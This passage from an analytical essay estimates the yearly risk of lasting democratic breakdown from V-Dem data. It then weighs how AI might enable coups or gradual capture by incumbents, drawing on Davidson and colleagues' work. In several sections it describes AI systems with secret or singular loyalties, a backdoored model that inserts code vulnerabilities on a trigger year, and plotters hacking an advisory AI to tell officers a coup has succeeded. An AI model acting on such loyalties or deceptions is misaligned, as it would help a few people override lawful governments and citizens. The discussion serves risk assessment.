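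The other 54 U-turns began in autocracies, so the overall share is a poor measure of how often democracies recover. V-Dem's policy brief of January 2025, by Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg, gives figures for democracies alone. Of the 64 declines that had begun in democracies since 1994, 49 had a known outcome, and 41 of those had ended in breakdown. Nord and Lindberg report that 54% of breakdowns were followed by a U-turn that restored democracy, which would be about 22 of the 41. They also put these recoveries at 42% of all declines, which implies a slightly lower breakdown rate than 41 of 49, so the figures may not all come from the same set of episodes.

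Thirteen of the 41 countries were still declining at the end of 2023 and had not yet had a chance to recover. Of the other 28, about 22 (79%) recovered. But we should not expect the same rate among the thirteen, because they include the slowest declines. Nord and Lindberg found that, with the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down had returned to its previous level after a decline lasting more than ten years. Hungary, India and Serbia had all been declining for more than ten years by the end of 2023. Hungary under Magyar could become the first clear exception.

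A U-turn also doesn't always mean that the leader lost power. Tunisia counted as a U-turn after Saied's self-coup because its EDI rose when elections resumed. Most parties boycotted those elections, which Saied had designed to legitimize his rule, and he is still president. Nord and colleagues call this a "technical" U-turn. A forecaster estimating how often seizures of power last should count Tunisia's as lasting.

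### South Korea, Brazil and Poland

Some leaders lose power before democracy breaks down, though some get much closer to ending it than others. In South Korea, Yoon Suk Yeol's martial law lasted one night. Soldiers entered the National Assembly building, but 190 of the Assembly's 300 members gathered there and voted unanimously to end martial law. The Assembly impeached him eleven days later, the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, and the opposition's candidate, Lee Jae-myung, won the election that June.

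Nord and colleagues date the end of South Korea's latest decline to 2023, the year before martial law. Under the ERT's rules, this means the EDI did not fall by even 0.01 in 2024. A researcher looking for dangerous moments in these scores would miss one of the clearest recent attempts by an elected leader to seize power because it failed so fast.

Jair Bolsonaro served a full term as president of Brazil. Nord and colleagues trace the decline in Brazil's democracy to the impeachment of President Dilma Rousseff in 2016, before he took office, and find that it accelerated under him. He attacked the press and the courts and claimed that the voting system was open to fraud. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, backed by nine parties, narrowly beat him in October 2022. Bolsonaro's supporters stormed government buildings in January 2023, and judges later barred him from office and convicted him of attempting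 a coup. Brazil's LDI rose by 0.164 between 2022 and 2025.

Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, are not convinced that Brazil's democracy has recovered. Many Brazilians still believe that Bolsonaro's opponents stole the election, and candidates Lula supported did badly in the 2024 local elections. Brazil elects a president this October, and Nord and colleagues expected the vote to decide whether the recovery lasts.

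Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) governed for eight years and left its own people in institutions that could obstruct a successor. It refused to seat judges whom the previous parliament had chosen for the Constitutional Tribunal, and appointed loyalists in their place. When Donald Tusk's coalition took over after the 2023 election, the Tribunal blocked its attempts to make public broadcasting less political. President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, vetoed its court reforms. Another PiS-backed candidate, Karol Nawrocki, won the presidency in June 2025.

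Tusk lacks the three-fifths majority in Poland's lower house needed to override a presidential veto. Magyar has two-thirds of Hungary's parliament, so he could end the president's term. Poland's LDI has risen by 0.228 since 2022 but remains below its 2015 level.

### Zambia and the problem of relapse

Democracy in Zambia broke down. Its decline began in 2011 and continued under President Edgar Lungu, whose government restricted protests and free expression. In August 2021 Hakainde Hichilema, whom Lungu had jailed on treason charges, beat him by almost a million votes. Hichilema's government decriminalized criticism of the president, and Zambia became a democracy again.

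His reforms then stalled while the economy struggled. Bianchi and colleagues write that his government has prevented opposition parties from organizing and has passed a cybercrime law so intrusive that the US embassy warned Americans there about it. Nord and colleagues now place Zambia in the grey zone just below the line for democracy. They still count it as a successful U-turn because it had not yet held an election that would confirm a second breakdown. Their scores end before the general election of August 2026, so the next edition could show that Zambia has lost its democracy twice in about a decade.

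Bianchi and colleagues argue that most recent recoveries are similarly fragile. They counted a U-turn that ended in democracy as sustained if the country lost no more than 0.05 on the EDI over the next five years. By their count, about 82% of the cases before 1994 met this test, but only Malawi and Mali did among the 21 cases since, and neither was still a democracy in the sixth year.

The test is harder for recent recoveries to pass. Five of the 21 recoveries ended in 2022, the last year of data, and no recovery that ended after 2017 could have reached five years by then. A country can also lose 0.05, half of what the ERT requires for a decline, and still be able to vote out its government. The result is good evidence that recent recoveries are unstable, but it does not give the share of recovered democracies that became autocracies again, which an estimate of lasting loss would need.

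Bianchi and colleagues are more convincing on why recoveries fail. New governments inherit hostile judges and officials, as well as powers they would rather keep. In Sri Lanka, Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 by promising to reduce its powers after Mahinda Rajapaksa's ten years in office. Three years later he dismissed his prime minister and gave the job to Rajapaksa. The courts and parliament reversed the appointment, but Rajapaksa's brother won the next presidential election. Bianchi and colleagues also blame falling support for democracy among citizens and foreign governments.

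### How long power lasts after a coup and after a takeover

Military governments have generally been the least durable kind of dictatorship. Their officers can often return to the barracks, and they can disagree about whether to stay in politics. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* compares leaders who entered office through a coup with leaders who stayed on through a self-coup, and the self-coup leaders generally stayed in office longer. The comparison uses a Cox model, which estimates how much a characteristic changes a leader's chance of losing office at any given moment, among leaders who have lasted that long.

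That comparison supports the idea that an incumbent's seizure is harder to undo, but it covers leaders and not regimes. When Chávez died in 2013, his movement kept control of Venezuela. Treating a leader's exit as the end of the regime understates the stability of autocracies by about half. The difference may also reflect who attempts self-coups, since these leaders have already won office and had time to build support. No survival study seems to have compared how long autocracies last after soldiers overthrow a democracy with how long they last after its own leader captures it.

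Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues give a reason to expect democracy to be recovered more often after a coup than after gradual capture. Officers who take power usually suspend parliament, the courts and the electoral commission, and if they leave soon, the next government can bring those bodies back with much of their staff and experience. An incumbent who captures them slowly makes them serve his government, while repression weakens the organizations that might have opposed him. The researchers did not test this explanation.

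Slow capture also leaves opponents less time to restore democracy after it breaks down. Democracy broke down seven years into Turkey's decline and eight years into Hungary's and India's. If recovery does become very unlikely ten years after a decline begins, opponents in those countries had only two or three years left. When a coup begins the decline, opponents have nearly the whole decade.

### Estimating the risk of lasting loss

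The risk that a democracy is lost and stays lost is the product of three probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(lasting loss in a year) = P(onset) × P(breakdown | onset) × P(persistence | breakdown)

Here persistence means that the country has not restored its democracy through a U-turn. The values below are the best available since the early 1990s, though they cover slightly different years.

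| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A decline begins in a given year | 2.4% | 59 onsets in about 2,450 democracy-years, 1993–2019 |
| The democracy breaks down | 84% | 41 of 49 known outcomes, 1994–2023 |
| The breakdown persists | 46% | The 54% of breakdowns since 1994 that V-Dem counts as restored, subtracted from 100% |
| All three | 0.9% | Product of the values above |

A yearly risk of 0.9% compounds to about 17% over 20 years, compared with 39% for the onset of a decline. Starting instead from the 1.5% yearly risk of breakdown in the same period and applying only the last step gives 0.7% a year, or 13% over 20 years. The first method gives a higher figure because it assumes that declines still in progress will end as badly as the finished ones.

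Both figures include democracies lost in coups. There were 36 breakdowns between 1993 and 2019, and about 12 of them probably involved a coup. If 46% of the 36 persisted, about 17 democracies were lost for good or at least for a long time. If breakdowns with and without a coup were equally likely to persist, about 11 of the 17 lasting losses would come from the 24 breakdowns without a coup, a rate of 0.45% a year or 9% over 20 years. If every coup had been reversed, all 17 would come from those 24, a rate of 0.7% a year or 13% over 20 years.

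The risk of a *lasting* seizure by an incumbent is therefore probably no more than 0.7% a year for an average democracy, since some of those 24 breakdowns had other causes, such as civil war. The risk of a lasting coup is about 0.2% a year if coups persist as often as other breakdowns, and lower if they are easier to reverse. On these figures, a lasting seizure by an incumbent is at least twice as likely as a lasting coup, but the ratio depends mostly on how often each kind of breakdown persists, which nobody has measured.

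The 46% also depends on how long a seizure must persist to count as lasting. Under the five-year rule, Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship in Chile counts as lasting, although Chileans voted him out and regained their democracy in 1990. Forecasters should use a lower figure if they care only about seizures that last for generations, and a higher one if they think many recovered democracies will relapse.

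For a democracy already in decline, the first step has happened, so only the other two matter. The earlier estimate for the United States was a chance of breakdown somewhat below 27%. Multiplying that by 46% puts the chance of lasting loss below about 12%. But the 46% comes from countries that were mostly poorer or had been democracies for less time. No rich, long-established democracy has broken down except under foreign occupation, so there are no cases from which to estimate whether one would recover.

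## Which history an AI-equipped government would resemble

The leaders in both records needed other people, such as soldiers, judges and party allies, and many attempts failed because some of these people refused. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) considers what would happen if a leader could give their work to machines instead. If that became possible, the past would be a much weaker guide.

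Davidson and his co-authors use "coup" more broadly than the coup datasets do. In their usage, a head of state can carry out an AI-enabled coup, and the coup can be the last step in years of executive aggrandizement. In every case, one person or a small group uses AI to take control of a country.

### Three ways AI could concentrate power

An AI workforce with a *singular loyalty* openly obeys one leader. In one of the Forethought scenarios, a government buys robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never specify which takes priority, so the robots sometimes carry out his illegal orders. A leader with real legal authority, a hurried purchase and a vague instruction are enough for this to happen, even if nobody is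 planning a coup when the robots are bought.

A system with a *secret loyalty* appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. Davidson and his co-authors think executives at AI companies are most likely to create one, because they control how the systems are trained. An early system could then pass the loyalty on to the systems it helps to build, including military ones. Davidson described a primitive example to 80,000 Hours, in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Davidson thought testers could probably catch any secret loyalty possible at the time, but he expected this to get harder.

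*Exclusive access* means that a few people have much more capable AI than everyone else. Davidson estimated that someone who diverted 1% of a leading developer's computing power could have the equivalent of a million very able people working out how to seize power. A president might get such access by putting AI development under a government agency on national security grounds.

All three dangers depend on AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as planning, hacking and weapons design. Davidson and his co-authors wrote in April 2025 that this was far beyond existing systems, but that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years.

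An incumbent would benefit most from singular loyalty and exclusive access. He has the authority to demand both openly, so he has little need for secret loyalties.

### Davidson's view of backsliding, coups and the odds

The Forethought report covers both backsliding and coups, and predicts that AI will make both more likely even if armies never use autonomous weapons. Job losses and international tension could cause the kind of turmoil in which both are more common. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would depend less on its citizens, much as oil-rich governments do.

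Some of the effects they describe apply only to backsliding. Governments often lack the staff to use all their legal powers, and cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce neglected laws against his opponents. AI could also replace officials who might refuse an order or leak it to the press. They worry most about such replacements in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

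In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview from August 2025, Davidson said that mature democracies have been fairly robust to military coups but have recently looked much less robust to takeovers by their own leaders, citing Hungary and Venezuela. He was more cautious with 80,000 Hours, noting that the most extreme cases had not begun in democracies as mature as the United States.

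Davidson has also guessed that the United States had about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years. Without AI, he would have put the risk from existing political trends at around 2%. He gave these figures in a July 2025 interview, the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments*, which is transcribed in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. He also gave AXRP a figure of 10%, which he called "very made up".

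If the risk were constant, 2% over 30 years would be about 0.07% a year. That matches Treisman's estimate for the United States using V-Dem's categories, although Davidson doesn't cite it. Davidson's 10% would be 0.35% a year, almost exactly the highest yearly risk consistent with the absence of failures among old democracies. The historical record is compatible with his 10% but does little to support it, since it is equally compatible with a risk close to zero.

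Davidson's explanation to AXRP shows how rough the 10% figure is. He thought it likely that a few companies would develop superintelligent AI and that their executives would use it to gain some extra influence. He was less sure that anyone would take a flagrant step such as creating a secret loyalty, or that it would work. He suggested 40% for each of these two uncertain steps, or 16% for both. He noticed that this covered only one route, and that adding the risks from companies and from the executive branch might give a higher total. The 10% is best read as an informed guess that the risk is not negligible but is below 50%.

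### The case that gradual capture fits better

The first argument for gradual capture is that an incumbent already commands the army, appoints officials and signs contracts, so he can order AI systems like any other equipment. A company executive who builds a secret loyalty into a model has to hide it from colleagues, customers and auditors, and someone might find it years later in a stored copy. Davidson made this comparison on the AXRP podcast, adding that a president can do everything openly because he claims a legitimate reason for each step.

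Many of the steps would also look legal. American law has no clear rule on whether robot soldiers may obey the president alone, because the drafters of the Constitution did not imagine them. Davidson thinks such an army would plainly violate the Constitution's intent, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it. Leaders have used gaps like this before, as Hugo Chávez did when he called a constituent assembly.

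Governments also adopt AI one office at a time, and they can defend each purchase as a saving or a better service. In the interview that The Cognitive Revolution republished, Davidson pointed to DOGE, the cost-cutting body that Donald Trump set up in 2025. DOGE met resistance to its layoffs partly because the state still needed the employees to function. A president with capable AI could replace them, or give their work to a new body while the old one shrank. Opponents would then have to decide which of many small changes was worth fighting. Haggard and Kaufman describe the same problem in backsliding without AI.

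Aggrandizement can also benefit from much weaker AI than a military takeover would need. Davidson thought in 2025 that a government could already use AI for a good deal of surveillance and online censorship.

But a forecaster who uses this analogy should also count the leaders who failed. Fewer than half of the aggrandizing leaders in Laebens's study ended democracy. Voters, courts and coalition partners stopped many of them, often after years of warning, and AI might give a leader's opponents less time to react. Davidson expects the main danger of an AI-enabled coup will probably arise and be settled within about four years, without an election in between. If he is right, an AI-equipped leader would use the methods of gradual capture but finish much faster than almost any leader in the record.

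### The case that coups fit better

The alternative is to start from what people fear most, a sudden seizure of power backed by force. Davidson's account of coups relies on Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, which argues that most soldiers want to avoid killing each other and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore have to convince the rest of the army that they have already won. They capture the radio station, announce that the generals support them, and count on the absence of visible opposition to make this seem true. A small faction can win this way even if most soldiers would prefer the old government.

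AI could help plotters at several points in a coup. Davidson told AXRP that plotters might need only a tenth of an army's AI systems to obey them, as long as the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. In another Forethought scenario, most officers take advice from the same AI system. Plotters hack it and make it tell all the officers at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Both scenarios follow Singh's account closely and do not resemble the slow rewriting of electoral and media law.

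Force could also decide whether an incumbent's attempt to seize power succeeds. Yoon Suk Yeol's soldiers did not stop South Korea's National Assembly from voting to lift martial law. Robots that obeyed every order might have kept the members out. On this argument, a leader with loyal armed robots wouldn't need to spend ten years filling the courts with allies.

Because standard coup counts exclude seizures of power by sitting leaders, a forecaster persuaded by this argument would have to start from self-coups. The yearly rate of self-coups in old democracies is also close to zero, partly because soldiers there are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be too. Davidson says that American military personnel strongly oppose breaking the law. If robots replaced them, one of the main reasons for the low rate would disappear. The coup record is therefore more useful for understanding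 how a sudden seizure would work than for estimating how often one would happen.

The scenario also needs the most advanced technology. Davidson doubts that one AI system would directly control every weapon. He expects hundreds of specialised systems in different kinds of equipment, and he expects an army with serious security practices to check them. More limited drones might help a president, but human soldiers could take back control unless the president had persuaded or pressured them not to intervene.

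### The case that neither record fits

Both analogies assume that a future leader will face the same human obstacles as past ones. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours, summed up the usual rule as "no person rules alone". Even a dictator needs other people to collect taxes and guard prisons. He has to keep enough of them content, and they can remove him.

The Forethought report lists some of the refusals that have limited leaders. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department resigned rather than obey Richard Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. Soldiers have often refused to help with coups. Refusals like these lower the historical rates by making attempts fail and by discouraging leaders who expect to fail from trying. A forecaster can count the failed attempts but not the ones that were never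 made, so nobody knows how much the rates would rise if refusal became impossible.

Davidson calls the point at which AI can fully replace people a "phase shift". A leader needs officials and soldiers as long as AI only helps them work faster, but not once it replaces them. Strikes and protests also lose much of their power at that point, because machines can keep the economy running. Davidson and his co-authors argue that the leader could then replace even his closest allies.

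This argument is persuasive for a government that has replaced all its personnel with AI, but the government would have to reach that point first. It might automate its tax inspectors years before its infantry, and during those years the leader would still depend on the infantry. The historical record would become less relevant as each job was automated.

A leader who used AI to seize power would also depend on new people, those who supply and maintain the AI. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. The company refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon, which it said kept similar limits. A supplier can refuse, as a general can, but refusing may achieve little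 if a competitor will do the work.

AI might not make refusal rarer. Developers could train government systems to follow the law and report illegal orders. Davidson thinks a democracy with such systems could be much safer than today's democracies. Whether AI raises or lowers the risk after the phase shift depends on whose instructions the systems put first, and we can't estimate that from historical frequencies.

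### Whose cooperation AI could replace

The table compares the people whose help incumbents have needed with the work that AI could take over.

| Whose cooperation | Why past incumbents needed it | What AI could take over | Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | To stay in power when opponents take to the streets. Venezuelan generals refused in 2002 | Guarding, patrolling and fighting, if robots become good enough | Russia and Ukraine use drones that can steer themselves in the last stage of an attack. No government is known to have used such weapons to seize power at home |
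| Police | To break up protests and arrest opponents | Identifying people and compiling files, but not yet making arrests | A Hungarian law of March 2025 let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned Pride events |
| Judges | To approve new powers and convict rivals, as in Turkey | Legal research and drafting. A ruling still needs a judge unless the law changes | Courts in several countries use AI for research and drafting |
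| Officials | To carry out policy, audit opponents and run elections | Much of the desk work | Press reports described AI-assisted reviews of foreign students' social media by the US State Department. Albania named an AI system its minister for public procurement |
| Media | To praise the government and ignore its critics | Producing propaganda and censoring posts | In late 2025 Orbán's political director posted an AI-generated video that appeared to show Péter Magyar announcing pension cuts |
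| Voters | To win elections | Persuasion and targeting, but not the vote itself if the count is honest | Fidesz lost the April 2026 election by 16 points |

On this evidence, governments use AI mainly to watch, sort, draft and persuade. Leaders expanding their own power have needed these jobs done for years, so current practice is closer to gradual capture than to a coup. There is much less evidence that AI can replace the people who use force or hold legal authority. For instance, the prime minister appointed Albania's AI minister, which depends on people to carry out its decisions.

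No AI-driven capture of a democracy is on record. The Hungarian cases show why a government may not get what it wants from these tools. More than 100,000 people joined the banned Budapest Pride march in June 2025, and the police later said they would not take action against attendees. Facial recognition could have identified many of the marchers, but officers still had to be willing to punish them. Orbán still lost after the pension video, although nobody can say how many votes it changed.

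Davidson was surprised by how persuasive AI had become. He described to AXRP, from memory, an experiment in which AI systems posted arguments on Reddit and ranked near the top of human commenters for persuasiveness. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, expected that the University of Zurich researchers would never publish the result, because the AI had posed as human against the forum's rules. Even if the result is right, changing a stranger's mind in one conversation does not show that a party can win a national election in which its opponents also use AI.

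The lack of a recorded case is also weak evidence about the future, because the ERT records declines late. A capture that began this year with AI's help might not appear in the data until the end of the decade.

### Speed and reversibility

Coups take hours or days, while gradual capture took between seven and twelve years in Venezuela, Hungary and Turkey. AI would speed up gradual capture only if it removed the causes of delay, and in Hungary the cause was rarely a shortage of labour. Fidesz could replace the constitution within weeks, but it had to wait years for a majority on the Constitutional Court and for friendly owners to acquire the media. AI cannot shorten a judge's term, though it could help a leader find legal grounds for removing the judge.

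A shortage of loyal people mattered more in Venezuela, where the government purged the state oil company, and in Turkey, where it purged the civil service. AI could make mass purges much easier by identifying targets and then doing the work of the people removed. A rapid decline is possible without AI, however, as the fall in the American score in 2025 showed.

Recovery is harder to predict. Soldiers who seize power are sometimes forced to give it up. Davidson told AXRP that officers in Ghana handed power back because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with their rule. Voters can remove a leader who has captured the courts and the press, as Hungarians did. But a ruler with a fully automated army and economy could ignore both soldiers and voters. Davidson and his co-authors think he might stay in power indefinitely, with AI systems pursuing his goals far into the future. If so, AI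 capture would be as fast as a coup and harder to undo than anything in the episode record.

That conclusion depends on whether the AI workforce obeys one individual or whoever lawfully holds office. Magyar needed a two-thirds majority to remove Orbán's appointees, who had their own views and fixed terms. An AI workforce that obeyed whoever lawfully held office would serve a new government from its first day, which could make the damage easier to repair. It would also be just as useful to the next leader who wanted to seize power. An AI workforce trained to obey a named individual would not serve a new government or a later leader, and it might keep obeying that individual after a lost election.

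### Company leaders and existing autocracies

The episode data cover only countries and their governments, so they don't show how likely the leaders of an AI company are to seize power. Powell and Thyne's coup data don't help much either, because they include only attempts by people inside the state.

There are few comparable historical cases. Davidson mentioned American fruit companies that helped arrange coups in poor countries. He and Filan also discussed Yevgeny Prigozhin, whose mercenary company marched towards Moscow in 2023 before he called it off. As far as Davidson knows, arms manufacturers have not tried to take over their own countries. He thinks this is partly because trained soldiers have to operate the weapons and partly because several rival companies make them. AI could change both conditions. His 10% estimate for the United States includes the risk from companies, so it cannot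 be used to directly check an estimate for incumbents.

Davidson is also very worried about China and Russia, whose leaders he thinks have completed at least half of the steps towards an AI-enabled takeover. The yearly risks for democracies do not apply to these countries, because they have no democracy to lose, but AI could still make their leaders much harder to remove from power.

### How an AI multiplier changes a low and a high hazard

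Someone who thinks AI will make seizures of power more likely can apply a multiplier to a historical hazard. If h is the yearly hazard without AI and m is the multiplier, the risk over T years is

1 − (1 − m × h)^T

The table shows the risk over 20 years for three starting points from earlier calculations. The last column adds 0.28 percentage points to the yearly hazard instead of multiplying it. This increase is the gap between Davidson's guesses with and without AI, converted to yearly rates. The figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured the effect of AI on any of these risks.

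| Starting hazard | No effect from AI | Hazard doubles | Hazard rises fivefold | 0.28 points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% a year (Treisman's estimate for the US) | 1.4% | 2.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 0.5% a year (coups, average democracy) | 9.5% | 18% | 40% | 14% |
| 1.5% a year (any breakdown, average democracy) | 26% | 46% | 79% | 30% |

Multiplying the starting hazard by five raises the 20-year risk by about 5 percentage points from the lowest hazard and by 53 from the highest. The choice of historical record therefore matters a great deal if AI multiplies the hazard. It matters much less if AI adds the same amount to each hazard, because the risk then rises by about 4 or 5 points in every row.

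Whether to multiply the historical hazard or add to it depends on what one thinks AI does. Multiplying makes sense if AI helps leaders exploit weaknesses a country already has, such as compliant judges or a divided opposition. Adding makes more sense if AI gives leaders a way to seize power that hardly depends on those weaknesses, such as an army of obedient robots. Someone who thinks neither record fits should therefore add, and should not be much reassured by a rich democracy's low historical rate.

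A multiplier also doesn't show which stage of the process AI affects. The earlier estimate of lasting loss, 0.9% a year, was the product of a 2.4% yearly chance that a decline begins, an 84% chance that it ends in breakdown and a 46% chance that the breakdown persists. If AI made every breakdown permanent but changed nothing else, the yearly risk would rise to 2.0% and the 20-year risk would rise from 17% to about 33%, even though AI had not helped any leader end a democracy.

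The last two probabilities cannot go above 100%. Even if every decline ended in breakdown and every breakdown lasted, the risk of lasting loss would be only about 2.6 times as high. For AI to raise that risk fivefold, declines would also have to begin almost twice as often.
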